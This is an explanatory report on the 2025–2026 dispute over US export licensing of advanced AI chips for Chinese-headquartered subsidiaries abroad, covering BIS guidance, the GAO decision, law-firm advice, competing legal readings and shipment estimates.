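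BIS's second document was a policy statement on the use of chips to train AI models. In it, BIS (2025) relied on the "catch-all" controls in part 744 of the EAR, which can require a license for otherwise uncontrolled transactions if the seller knows that they will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS gave three examples:

- A seller exports chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
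- Chips already in a data center change hands within the country, and the new user will train models for such a company.
- An American provides support or services that may assist that kind of training.

In each case, a license may be required if there is "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS warned that, even if nobody has broken the rules, it could add a foreign company that trains such models to the Entity List, its list of organizations that face special license requirements.

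Law firms differed on how much this changed. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* called it a quiet expansion of the catch-all controls that put data centers on notice about their Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster read it as a check in two steps. Sellers should first ask whether the chips will train models for a customer located or headquartered in a D:5 country, which is a red flag, and then whether they have "knowledge" of a military or weapons use. On either view, the policy is narrower than the headquarters requirement. Under the 2023 rule, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a license for Nvidia servers even if it wanted them for a shopping app. Nothing in the policy statement covers that purchase. (It doesn't cover running a finished model, either, although BIS had advertised it in the press release as a warning about both "training and inference.")

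The last document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), is about advanced chips from Chinese companies. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, use or service an item if they know that someone has violated the EAR, or is about to, in connection with it. BIS presumed that the prohibition applied to three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, because they had probably been made without a required US license. It warned that other advanced chips could fall under the prohibition if their developer or producer was located or headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or had its ultimate parent there.

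On May 13, BIS came closest to addressing the disputed question in a footnote to this document. BIS listed the steps in making a Chinese-designed chip that would probably require a license, including shipping the finished chip from the factory to China "or PRC headquartered company." It cited section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) for the license requirement. Only the AI Diffusion Rule's version of that paragraph covers a Chinese-headquartered buyer in a country like Malaysia, and Kessler had just told his staff not to enforce that rule.

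BIS may have meant that the part about Chinese-headquartered buyers was still in effect under section 742.6, which is what it said a year later. But whoever wrote the footnote may just have looked up the current regulations. A seller of Nvidia servers would have had to read very closely to find the citation in a document about Huawei, and even then could not have been sure what it meant.

### What law firms told their clients

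In the following days and weeks, law firms published alerts about what was left of the chip controls. In *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Kirkland & Ellis reasoned that rescinding the newer rule would bring the older ones back into effect. It concluded without qualification that sellers still needed a license for any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, including subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and that BIS would generally presume denial.

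Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* was more careful and came closest to raising the question. It noted that the relevant text of the EAR "still remain[s] unchanged," but that "for compliance purposes" the announcement appeared to restore the rules to their earlier state. It concluded that .a items "likely" still required a license worldwide for Chinese-headquartered companies, citing section 744.23(a)(3). But the text of that paragraph had not covered .a items since January. The citation supports the conclusion only if the announcement also undid their removal, an assumption Baker McKenzie did not discuss.

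Other firms described the surviving controls by country. Miller & Chevalier wrote that they would "revert to the December 2024 status quo," with sales allowed to many destinations and strict controls on country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The December 2024 rules included the headquarters requirement, so the firm's answer may have been the same as Kirkland's, but it didn't say so. Morrison Foerster wrote that the older controls on China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries remained, but it listed the status of the controls on AI model weights as an open question. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* called the earlier chip rules "unaffected by the rescission."

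They also disagreed about what had happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale described it in a headline as "officially paused." Crowell & Moring incorrectly wrote in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), published on May 19, that BIS had "formally rescinded" it. A year later, the firm wrote in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) of an "ambiguity created by the AI Diffusion Rule rollback."

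None of these eight firms, Akin included, mentioned in its alert that the AI Diffusion Rule had removed .a items from section 744.23, or that Chinese subsidiaries could now buy Blackwell servers without a license. A lawyer who remembered the 2023 rules would naturally assume that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule restored them. Public alerts are short and general, so they are limited evidence of what lawyers told particular clients in private. But anyone relying on the alerts in the summer of 2025 would have had little reason to think there was a gap.

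### The replacement rule

A replacement rule could have settled the matter within months, but two industry sources quoted in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) said that by July 2025 the administration was considering whether to issue one at all. The administration was in trade talks with China, and the article suggested that having no new rule would give it more flexibility. Officials had also recently approved sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Semafor that the administration's "tech side" seemed to have the upper hand for the moment.

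In September, the plan was still on BIS's agenda of upcoming regulations, under the title "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion." Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) listed it among other planned rules. According to the agenda entry, quoted in the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS intended to "rescind portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule's changes and issue a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology.

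BIS had rejected the whole rule in the press release, but the word "portions" suggests that it might rescind only part. In that case, someone would have to decide which amendments to keep, and BIS would have to choose openly whether to keep the removal of .a items from section 744.23.

On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important regulations before agencies publish them. BIS withdrew it on March 13. Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld (2026) reported that the notice on the office's website included no reason. A US official told Reuters that the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft," according to a later version of Freifeld's story.

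The government never published the draft, so it is known only from press reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the draft would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. If so, the administration had returned to something like the worldwide requirement it had denounced ten months earlier. Such a requirement would also have covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, whether or not the older headquarters requirement still applied.

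The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not explained why it stayed silent about Chinese subsidiaries for a year. One likely reason is that it expected a new rule to make the question irrelevant. Clarifying the old rules in the meantime would have meant admitting that "not enforcing" the AI Diffusion Rule was more complicated than the press release suggested. Few people may have asked, too. In its guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS wrote that it had received questions about the requirement "recently."

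### The GAO decision

While BIS was working on the draft, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged the press release. In a letter dated November 19, 2025, she asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act.

Congress passed that law in 1996 to keep a closer watch on federal agencies. Before a rule can take effect, the agency has to send it to the House, the Senate and the Comptroller General. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule. If a disapproval resolution becomes law, the rule has no force. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress, because it did not think the release was a rule.

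The Congressional Review Act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition of a rule, which includes agency statements with "future effect" that implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, or that describe an agency's procedures. But it exempts rules that apply only to particular parties, rules about an agency's own management or personnel, and procedural rules that do not "substantially affect the rights or obligations of non-agency parties."

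GAO asked Commerce for its legal views in December 2025 and received them at the end of January. Commerce argued that the press release was not a final action because it only started a process that would end with a new regulation, and that the AI Diffusion Rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until then. Commerce relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 decision by a federal appeals court, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Commerce also argued that the order not to enforce the rule merely informed the public how the department would use its discretion.

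In decision B-337935, issued on May 12, 2026, GAO considered the planned rescission separately from the order not to enforce the rule. It accepted Commerce's argument about the rescission, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule and there was nothing final to review. But GAO did not consider the order preliminary. Commerce had not asked for comments on it or published a draft, and was already acting as if the rule were gone. GAO thought *Soundboard* did not help Commerce because that case was about when a private party can sue an agency, not when Congress is entitled to review an agency's action.

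GAO then considered the act's exemptions. The order applied to every exporter, so the exemption for particular parties did not apply, and neither did the one for personnel matters, because the order did much more than manage staff. The exemption for procedural rules was harder to judge, since an instruction to enforcement staff is partly about procedure. Commerce compared its order to two earlier policies GAO had reviewed. In 2018 the Justice Department had adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally, and the Department of Homeland Security had later ended a program that returned some migrants to Mexico while they waited for hearings. GAO had found that neither policy was subject to the act, because immigration law determined the migrants' rights and the policies did not change that law.

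GAO thought a credit union case from January 2026 was a better comparison. The National Credit Union Administration had announced in a press statement that certain credit unions no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. GAO had called that a substantive change because it removed an obligation and encouraged credit unions to behave differently. Commerce had likewise suspended an entire set of licensing requirements and exceptions. Commerce had also told GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties," which GAO quoted as evidence that the order affected the rights and obligations of people outside the agency.

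GAO therefore concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress and the Comptroller General before it could take effect. GAO also wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finishes rescinding it.

### What the decision meant for exporters

A strict reading of the decision was alarming for anyone who had sold .a items abroad since May 2025. If the AI Diffusion Rule was still law, sellers needed a license or an exception to send Blackwell servers to any foreign country. If the non-enforcement policy could not take effect until Congress had received it, exporters had been relying on a promise BIS had made improperly.

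In practice, little changed. GAO can give legal opinions but cannot order BIS to enforce a rule or penalize an exporter. Congress could have passed a resolution disapproving the policy, but only with the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump was unlikely to sign one against his own administration. A company selling to a locally owned data center in Malaysia could still reasonably expect BIS not to take action against it.

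The decision's effect on sales to Chinese subsidiaries was less clear. GAO did not discuss the headquarters requirement or section 744.23, and it left BIS's three guidance documents out of its analysis. Its statement that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in effect suggests that these sales had legally required a license all along, under the worldwide requirement. But GAO also wrote that the order not to enforce "effectively sets aside the AI Diffusion Rule's revisions to EAR." Someone who took that phrase literally could argue that the order had also set aside the removal of .a items from section 744.23, so that the older requirement applied again in practice. GAO probably did not have this in mind, since its examples were all requirements and exceptions that the rule had added.

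Sellers still did not know whether BIS, the only agency that could tell them, would enforce a license requirement for a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. BIS answered 19 days later. Its answer did not mention GAO, but it relied on the worldwide requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which existed only because the AI Diffusion Rule had not been rescinded.

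## Was a license still required? The competing readings

BIS said that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia had needed a license for Blackwell servers all along, but some officials in the same administration thought it had not needed one since May 2025.

Nobody disputes the basic facts. From January 2025, the only general license requirement for .a items going to such a subsidiary was the worldwide one in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). The AI Diffusion Rule had put it there, and in May 2025 BIS told its staff not to enforce that rule but left the text in the regulations. Officials and lawyers have drawn four different conclusions:

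- BIS had suspended only what was new in the AI Diffusion Rule, so it was still enforcing the older headquarters requirement.
- BIS had suspended the whole rule, so the seller did not need a license.
- Sellers were back under the 2023 rules, including the "knowledge" condition.
- The worldwide requirement was still law, so an unlicensed sale was a violation even if BIS chose to ignore it.

### The dispute inside the administration

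The question became urgent because of an anonymous memo dated Friday, May 29, 2026, and titled "The floodgates have quietly opened." Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin saw a copy. Mackenzie Hawkins reported in Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that people outside the administration had written the memo and that it spread rapidly through the government. BIS published its guidance that Sunday, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, called "a rare weekend release."

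The memo argued that BIS had opened two loopholes, one for Chinese subsidiaries and one for chip factories. In a passage that Hawkins quoted, it concluded that Washington had in effect stopped restricting Chinese companies' access to top AI chips. That was an overstatement, because Nvidia and AMD had separate obligations covering their own sales to Chinese customers anywhere, and BIS was widely understood to be still enforcing the controls on China itself. The argument about subsidiaries mattered mainly for companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers and sell the servers in other countries.

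According to Hawkins, officials spent the next week arguing about what their own policy had been for the past year. At least some believed that BIS's May 2025 decisions had made the sales legal until the Sunday notice, and some export control practitioners privately agreed. A BIS official said the loophole had never existed and that anyone who had shipped AI chips to Chinese firms without a license had violated the rules. The administration was looking into whether companies had done so.

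All these officials spoke anonymously, so it is unclear how many took each side or how senior they were. But others besides the memo's writers believed there was a loophole. An Nvidia official told Hawkins that the company knew of the argument, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, made the argument publicly on the day of the guidance. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of a House panel on China, praised BIS for moving to "close this loophole," though by BIS's account no loophole had existed.

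### The alleged advisory opinion

The memo also claimed that in spring 2026 BIS had confirmed to a company, in a "written advisory opinion", that the company did not need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in most countries. An advisory opinion is BIS's formal reply to someone who asks how the regulations apply to them.

The memo gave no evidence for this, and the BIS official told Hawkins that it was false. Hawkins then asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, and the official said the agency was reviewing its records. That reply leaves open the possibility of a less formal confirmation, such as an email from a licensing officer, but a careful official would also say this before checking. As of early December 2026, no such document appears to be public.

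If BIS wrote such an opinion, it could hardly claim to have enforced the headquarters requirement all along, and the company that received the opinion would have an excellent defense. But the opinion might have depended on facts about one buyer, such as whether its headquarters was really in China. Without the document, the claim deserves little weight.

### BIS's view that the old requirement was never suspended

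In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned as follows:

1. The headquarters requirement dates from November 2023.
2. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it to section 742.6 for .a items but did not end it.
3. In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing only the rule's "new compliance requirements."
4. The headquarters requirement was not new, so BIS was still enforcing it.

The claim about what BIS stopped enforcing is the weak point. In the May 2025 press release, Jeffrey Kessler instructed his staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. He made no exception for requirements that predated the rule, and the release did not mention Chinese subsidiaries.

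BIS can point to the reasons it gave at the time, the burden of new requirements and the harm to relations with dozens of countries. Neither is a reason to stop controlling sales to Chinese companies. Some lawyers also described the announcement more narrowly than BIS had. In an update to its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS would not enforce the rule or its "export license and compliance requirements that are effective on May 15, 2025." The worldwide license requirement was one of those, so even on this description BIS had suspended the paragraph it now relies on, unless it had kept part of it without saying so.

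BIS's conduct further supports its account. In January 2026, four months before the memo, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review for chips like the H200. The revision amended the review policy for .a items in section 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(A)(1), a paragraph that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. BIS would have had no reason to amend that paragraph if it considered the whole rule no longer in effect, so it was already treating some of the rule's text as in effect. However, this shows only that BIS still required licenses for China, not that it required them for subsidiaries elsewhere.

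Hawkins also reported that some companies continued to apply for licenses, including to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. These companies either thought they needed a license or wanted to be safe. It would be more useful to know how BIS handled the applications, which Hawkins did not report. BIS's account would be supported if it reviewed them in the normal way and contradicted if it returned them as unnecessary.

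The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since made its position harder to follow. In the November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced," but also that "at present" sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. According to its May guidance, that requirement for .a items was in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), a paragraph that came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Both statements can be true only if "the AI Diffusion Rule" means the new burdens in the rule and not all of its text. BIS may have used the name in that sense in May 2025 too, but it did not say so.

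The exception in BIS's guidance is also too narrow for BIS's own argument. BIS wrote that its non-enforcement policy for .a items applied "only to the extent such items are not for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. Taken literally, the policy would cover exports to a Saudi company's data center in Riyadh, although sellers had needed a license for Saudi Arabia since 2023. It would even cover exports to an American company's data center in Shanghai. Baker McKenzie's summary adds that the destination must also be outside D:5 and Macau, which excludes Shanghai but not Riyadh. BIS was answering a question about countries that were not on the 2023 list, so it probably assumed that the list still applied.

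BIS's account is coherent as an enforcement policy and fits what is known of the agency's conduct, but it is much less convincing as a description of what BIS told exporters in May 2025.

### The argument that the requirement had lapsed

The officials who thought the sales were legal could start from *Part 736* of the EAR, which allows a transaction without a license "unless the regulations affirmatively state such a requirement." Section 744.23 no longer contained a requirement for .a items. Section 742.6 did, but only because of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had announced it would not enforce. On this reading, nothing required a license for Blackwell servers going to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia.

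But the regulations did still "affirmatively state" a requirement. The government's online edition, in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, still had the worldwide requirement on June 8, 2026, more than a year after the announcement. An agency does not repeal a rule by deciding not to enforce it, so the argument shows at most that BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement.

China poses a problem even for that weaker conclusion. The general license requirements for shipping .a items to China and to Malaysia were in the same paragraph. If BIS had suspended the whole rule and nothing had taken its place, a server company could have sent Blackwell servers to Beijing without a license unless a separate control, such as the Entity List, applied. Nobody seems to have believed this. Law firms told clients in May 2025 that the controls on China remained, and BIS would not have needed to relax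 its license policy for China in January 2026 if exporters could ship there without a license.

The .b chips create the same difficulty. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) replaced the entire paragraphs containing the country controls and the headquarters requirement, rather than just deleting a few item codes. The current requirements for .b chips were therefore also part of that rule. If BIS had stopped enforcing the whole rule, the general license requirements for AI chips would have disappeared almost entirely. BIS is unlikely to have intended this in a press release about strengthening export controls.

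Those who believe in the loophole therefore have to argue that the announcement ended the headquarters requirement but left the older country controls in place. According to Hawkins, people widely understood that BIS would continue to enforce controls on the 45 destinations that had needed a license since 2023, but BIS said nothing about the rest of the world.

But it is hard to explain why the controls on China would survive and those on Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere would not. Both came from the October 2023 rule, and by May 2025 both existed for .a items only as part of the worldwide requirement. If BIS was still enforcing the controls on China because they were older than the AI Diffusion Rule, it had the same reason to enforce them on Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia.

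BIS had widened the country controls until they covered the world, whereas it had removed the .a items from the headquarters paragraph. A defender of the loophole could cite this difference in the two requirements' histories, but a worldwide requirement covers a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia just as clearly as it covers a buyer in China.

A better argument for the narrow reading is that BIS, in its May 2025 guidance on diversion, told sellers that the chips needed a license for the countries on the 2023 list but did not mention a license for Chinese-headquartered buyers elsewhere. A seller could reasonably have concluded that BIS intended to enforce only the first requirement. The narrow reading is therefore a fairly plausible account of what exporters could learn from BIS, though it is unconvincing as an account of the law.

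### The return to the 2023 rules

Baker McKenzie described the effect of the May 2025 announcement as a "snapback." It reasoned that if BIS was not enforcing the January 2025 amendments, this "effectively meant a return to the end-user control" of 2023. On this reading, a seller needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, under the terms that had applied before the AI Diffusion Rule.

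This view has the advantage of treating all the amendments alike. Under it, the old country controls return for China and the old headquarters requirement for Malaysia, so no one has to explain why one survived without the other. It is also close to what Kirkland & Ellis and other firms assumed in May 2025.

The timing also supports this reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security had delayed compliance with the AI Diffusion Rule until two days after the May 2025 announcement, so in practice sellers could keep following the 2023 rules.

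However, a press release cannot restore deleted text to a regulation. If BIS accused a server company of violating section 744.23 by selling Blackwell servers to a Chinese subsidiary, the company could answer that the section did not list its servers. BIS could have avoided this problem in May 2025 by publishing a short rule that postponed the compliance date again. The changes, including the removal of .a items from section 744.23, would then not yet have applied to exporters.

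In its guidance, BIS based the requirement on section 742.6 rather than section 744.23. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* pointed out that section 742.6 has no "knowledge" condition, so BIS can take action against a seller that did not know about the Chinese parent.

The difference matters for a careful seller who was fooled by forged documents. That seller did nothing wrong under Baker McKenzie's account of a return to the 2023 control, but BIS could fine the seller under Hogan Lovells's account.

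Hogan Lovells warned that "moving forward" BIS could pursue cases on a strict liability basis, which leaves open how BIS would treat earlier sales. The firm also included .b items in the warning. That looks like a mistake, because the text published by BIS still has those items in the headquarters paragraph of section 744.23, and that section requires "knowledge."

Strict liability is also a problem for BIS's argument that it could keep enforcing the headquarters requirement because it predates the AI Diffusion Rule. The 2023 requirement applied only to sellers who had "knowledge" of the Chinese parent. Liability for sellers without it was new in January 2025, and BIS says it suspended what was new. The most consistent policy would therefore be to use section 742.6 as the legal basis but act only against sellers who had "knowledge," as in 2023. BIS did not mention "knowledge" in its guidance,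 so it is unclear whether it would accept this limit, though a seller who had been deceived would have a good argument for it.

### The requirement that stayed in the regulations

The simplest reading relies only on the text. Section 742.6 required a license to send .a items "to or within any destination worldwide," BIS had not rescinded that requirement, and no license exception covered a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that wanted Blackwell servers for a data center. A sale without a license was therefore a violation. GAO had given this reading some support when it wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

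Greenberg Traurig came close to this view in its advice to clients. It wrote that the non-enforcement policy was not a formal rescission, which left the possibility of "inadvertent violations due to industry-wide confusion." Its suggestion that companies review their recent sales and consider a voluntary self-disclosure would make little sense if the sales had been legal. In a voluntary self-disclosure, a company reports its own possible violation to BIS, usually in the hope of a smaller penalty.

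BIS's treatment of data centers also suggests that it thought some sales might have been violations. The guidance allowed "bona fide" operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Baker McKenzie and Hogan Lovells connected this permission to General Prohibition 10, the ban on knowingly using or servicing items involved in a violation. A Malaysian data center that had bought its servers legally would not have needed it.

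This reading is the strongest of the four as a statement of the written law, because it does not depend on what BIS meant by its press release. But the worldwide requirement applied equally to a locally owned data center in Malaysia, so many ordinary sales after May 2025 may also have been technical violations. BIS had plainly told exporters that it would not enforce the requirement against those sales, so it might not be able to punish a seller fairly even if the sale broke the rules.

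### Fair notice

Under the constitutional principle of fair notice, the US government, including its agencies, may not punish a person for breaking a rule if the person had no reasonable way to know what the rule required. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of its own toxic waste rules but threw out a $25,000 fine because the rules and the agency's statements had not made that interpretation clear enough to the company. A court could agree with BIS that a server company needed a license and still not let BIS fine it.

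The server company could make a reasonable case. The head of BIS had publicly told his staff not to enforce the only rule that covered the sale, and BIS took more than a year to announce an exception. The company could not have inferred that exception from the text of the regulations, because the text required a license for every buyer and BIS was clearly ignoring that requirement for most of them. The company could also quote the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, under which BIS's rules are supposed to be "transparent, predictable, and timely."

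Officials in the administration disagreed about whether the sales to offshore Chinese subsidiaries were legal. Rosenbaum and Levitt wrote of "a time of uncertainty," and Morrison Foerster later wrote that since May 2025 there had been "a lack of clarity" about whether parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid.

BIS would have good answers. A promise not to enforce a rule is not a license, and a company that relies on such a promise takes the risk that it is narrower than it looks. The headquarters requirement had been well known since 2023, and Kirkland & Ellis told clients in May 2025 that it still applied. On the day of the announcement, BIS advised sellers to find out whether a customer had a headquarters or parent in China. Morrison Foerster noted at the time that BIS had warned it could treat red flags and a lack of due diligence as aggravating factors in an enforcement case. A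 seller who was still unsure could have asked BIS for an advisory opinion.

A company that says it relied on the loophole faces another difficulty. To find the loophole, its lawyers would have had to notice that BIS had removed .a items from section 744.23. Anyone who read the regulations that closely would also have seen the worldwide requirement in section 742.6. The company would have known that the text still required a license, and would have been relying entirely on BIS not to enforce it. A company that had never checked the rules might seem more innocent, but it would have trouble explaining why it had stopped applying the 2023 requirement.

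The outcome would probably depend on how the seller behaved. A company that identified the Chinese parent, got written legal advice and kept honest records would have a serious defense against a fine and an even stronger one against a criminal charge. Hiding the parent's name or routing the order through a shell company would make both defenses much weaker, because people who believe a sale is legal do not usually disguise the buyer. The argument about notice would be very weak for any sale after May 31, 2026, since BIS had published its position by then.

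### Three sales under each reading

The table applies the readings to three sales during the disputed gap, each to a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China. Saudi Arabia represents the countries to which exports already required a license in 2023. The argument that the requirement lapsed has two rows because its strict and narrow versions lead to different results.

| Reading | Blackwell server, Malaysia | Blackwell server, Saudi Arabia | .b chip, Malaysia |
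|---|---|---|---|
| BIS suspended only the new requirements | License required under § 742.6 | License required under § 742.6 | License required under § 744.23 if the seller had "knowledge" |
| BIS suspended every part of the AI Diffusion Rule | No license required | No license required | No license required |
| BIS suspended the rule but kept the 2023 country controls | No license required | License required | License required if the seller had "knowledge" |
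| The 2023 rules returned in practice | License required if the seller had "knowledge" | License required | License required if the seller had "knowledge" |
| The text remained law | License required, though the seller may have a fair notice defense | License required, with a weak fair notice defense | License required if the seller had "knowledge" |

Under every reading except the strict version of the lapse argument, which hardly anyone would defend, the Saudi sale and a knowing sale of the .b chip require a license. These readings differ only on whether the Blackwell server in Malaysia needs one.

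Under the narrow version of the lapse argument, a seller who knew about the Chinese parent would need a license for a .b chip but not for a server full of far more powerful B200s. BIS surely did not intend this odd result, but agencies can write rules with unintended effects, especially when they suspend a complicated rule in a few sentences.

The first and last rows differ mainly for a buyer with no Chinese parent. If a Malaysian university bought a large cluster of Blackwell servers without a license, the sale violated the text of the regulations, but BIS had promised not to pursue the seller.

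A server company that wanted to be safe under every reading would have applied for a license before selling to the Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. It would probably have lost the sale, because BIS's policy was to presume denial. A competitor that relied on the lapse argument could have shipped the same servers without a license.

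## Who could have used the gap, and what is known about shipments

That competitor could not have been Nvidia or AMD, because separate letters from the US government bound both chip designers. The permissive reading, under which a company needed no license to sell to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia, mattered instead for businesses that build, distribute or resell servers.

### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

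An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling a particular company that it needs a license for certain products or customers. The name comes from the EAR, under which a seller can need a license because BIS has "informed" it of the requirement. BIS can send such a letter without issuing a rule or asking for public comments, and the letter binds only the company that receives it. BIS does not publish these letters, so outsiders usually learn of them because listed companies have to tell investors about restrictions that could hurt their sales.

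In its quarterly report of May 2026, Nvidia described two such notices. In July 2023, the government told the company it needed a license to send some A100 and H100 chips to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. Three months later, BIS extended its general rules to much of the Middle East. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia it needed a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just below the limits in the general rules. The requirement covered China, Macau and the other D:5 countries, as well as companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there.

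The April 2025 notice covers the H20 and any other Nvidia chip that matches or exceeds its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the speeds at which a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips. BIS probably wanted to stop Nvidia from replacing the H20 with a slightly different model. But a B200 has about twice the H20's memory bandwidth, so the notice covers Blackwell chips too. Nvidia was therefore subject to its own version of the headquarters requirement a month before the May 2025 announcement put the general one in doubt.

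After BIS published its guidance in May 2026, an Nvidia official told Freifeld and Potkin that nothing had changed for the company, because a Commerce Department letter already prevented it from shipping the chips. The official apparently did not identify the letter, but the April 2025 notice fits the description.

Less is public about AMD's letter. Nvidia and AMD both disclosed the new requirements in securities filings that April, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). AMD's filing concerned the MI308, its counterpart to the H20. Evertiq's *AMD braces for potential $800 million hit from US export controls* (2025) summarized the requirement as applying to D:5 countries and to companies headquartered there. The Commerce Department confirmed it was requiring licenses for the H20, the MI308 and their equivalents, according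 to a Reuters story in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

"Equivalents" could cover only chips of similar power, which would exclude AMD's much faster MI350 series. Hawkins reported that both companies face their own controls on AI chip sales to Chinese customers anywhere, which suggests that AMD's letter is as broad as Nvidia's. AMD did not answer Bloomberg's questions and had not responded to Reuters when its story appeared.

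### From the chip designer to the buyer

Data center operators usually buy AI chips already built into servers, and often from a company other than Nvidia. Nvidia's "direct customers" include server manufacturers, distributors, cloud providers and system integrators (companies that assemble complete installations). Its "indirect customers" buy Nvidia products from these companies.

Suppose a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary wants 100 Blackwell servers. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan and sells them to a Taiwanese server company. That company adds processors, memory, power supplies and cooling, and sells the finished servers to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to the subsidiary, which may never deal with Nvidia.

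The table shows which sales needed a license under the permissive reading, assuming that only Nvidia has received a letter and that each seller knows only its own customer.

| Sale of Blackwell chips or servers | License needed on the permissive reading? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, because of Nvidia's letter |
| Nvidia to a Taiwanese server company | No |
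| Server company to a distributor in Singapore | No |
| Distributor to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No |
| Distributor to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | Yes, because of the 2023 country controls |
| Distributor to a company on the Entity List, anywhere | Yes, because of the listing |

The dispute is about the distributor's sale to the subsidiary in Malaysia. The same question would arise if the server company sold to the subsidiary directly, or if a Malaysian data center resold servers it already owned.

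BIS could have removed the doubt for server companies by sending them letters like Nvidia's, but no such letters appear to be public. Few large companies would have needed one. Three direct customers, which Nvidia did not name, accounted for 54 percent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2026. Distributors and resellers would have been harder to cover, because there are more of them and BIS may not know all of them.

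Nvidia's letter also had some effect on its partners' sales. If Nvidia had sold chips to a server company knowing that they were meant for a Chinese subsidiary, it could hardly have defended the sale by arguing that its own customer was Taiwanese. The full text of the letter is not public, so it is unclear how far the requirement extends to indirect sales. Nvidia could also stop supplying a partner whose customers worried it. But it told investors that it has no physical control of its products after a sale and has to rely on the compliance programs of its customers and partners.

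### The estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips

The disputed gap lasted about twelve and a half months, from May 13, 2025 to May 31, 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) called it an "18-month enforcement gap," but even if counted from January 13, 2025, when BIS removed .a items from section 744.23, the gap would be sixteen and a half months.

The best-known figure for shipments in that period comes from a single anonymous source. Freifeld and Potkin wrote that it was unclear how many chips companies had exported, but one chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge" put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Their story does not explain how the source arrived at this number. It is also unclear whether the source counted only chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought, or also chips that other companies bought and rented to Chinese users.

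A rough calculation shows that the estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of chips is possible, though it is far from confirmed. If a Blackwell chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 to $50,000, then 200,000 chips, the smallest number that fits that description, would cost $8 billion to $10 billion. Nvidia's revenue from data center computing was $162 billion in the year to January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, so sales of that size would have been large but would not have stood out in its accounts.

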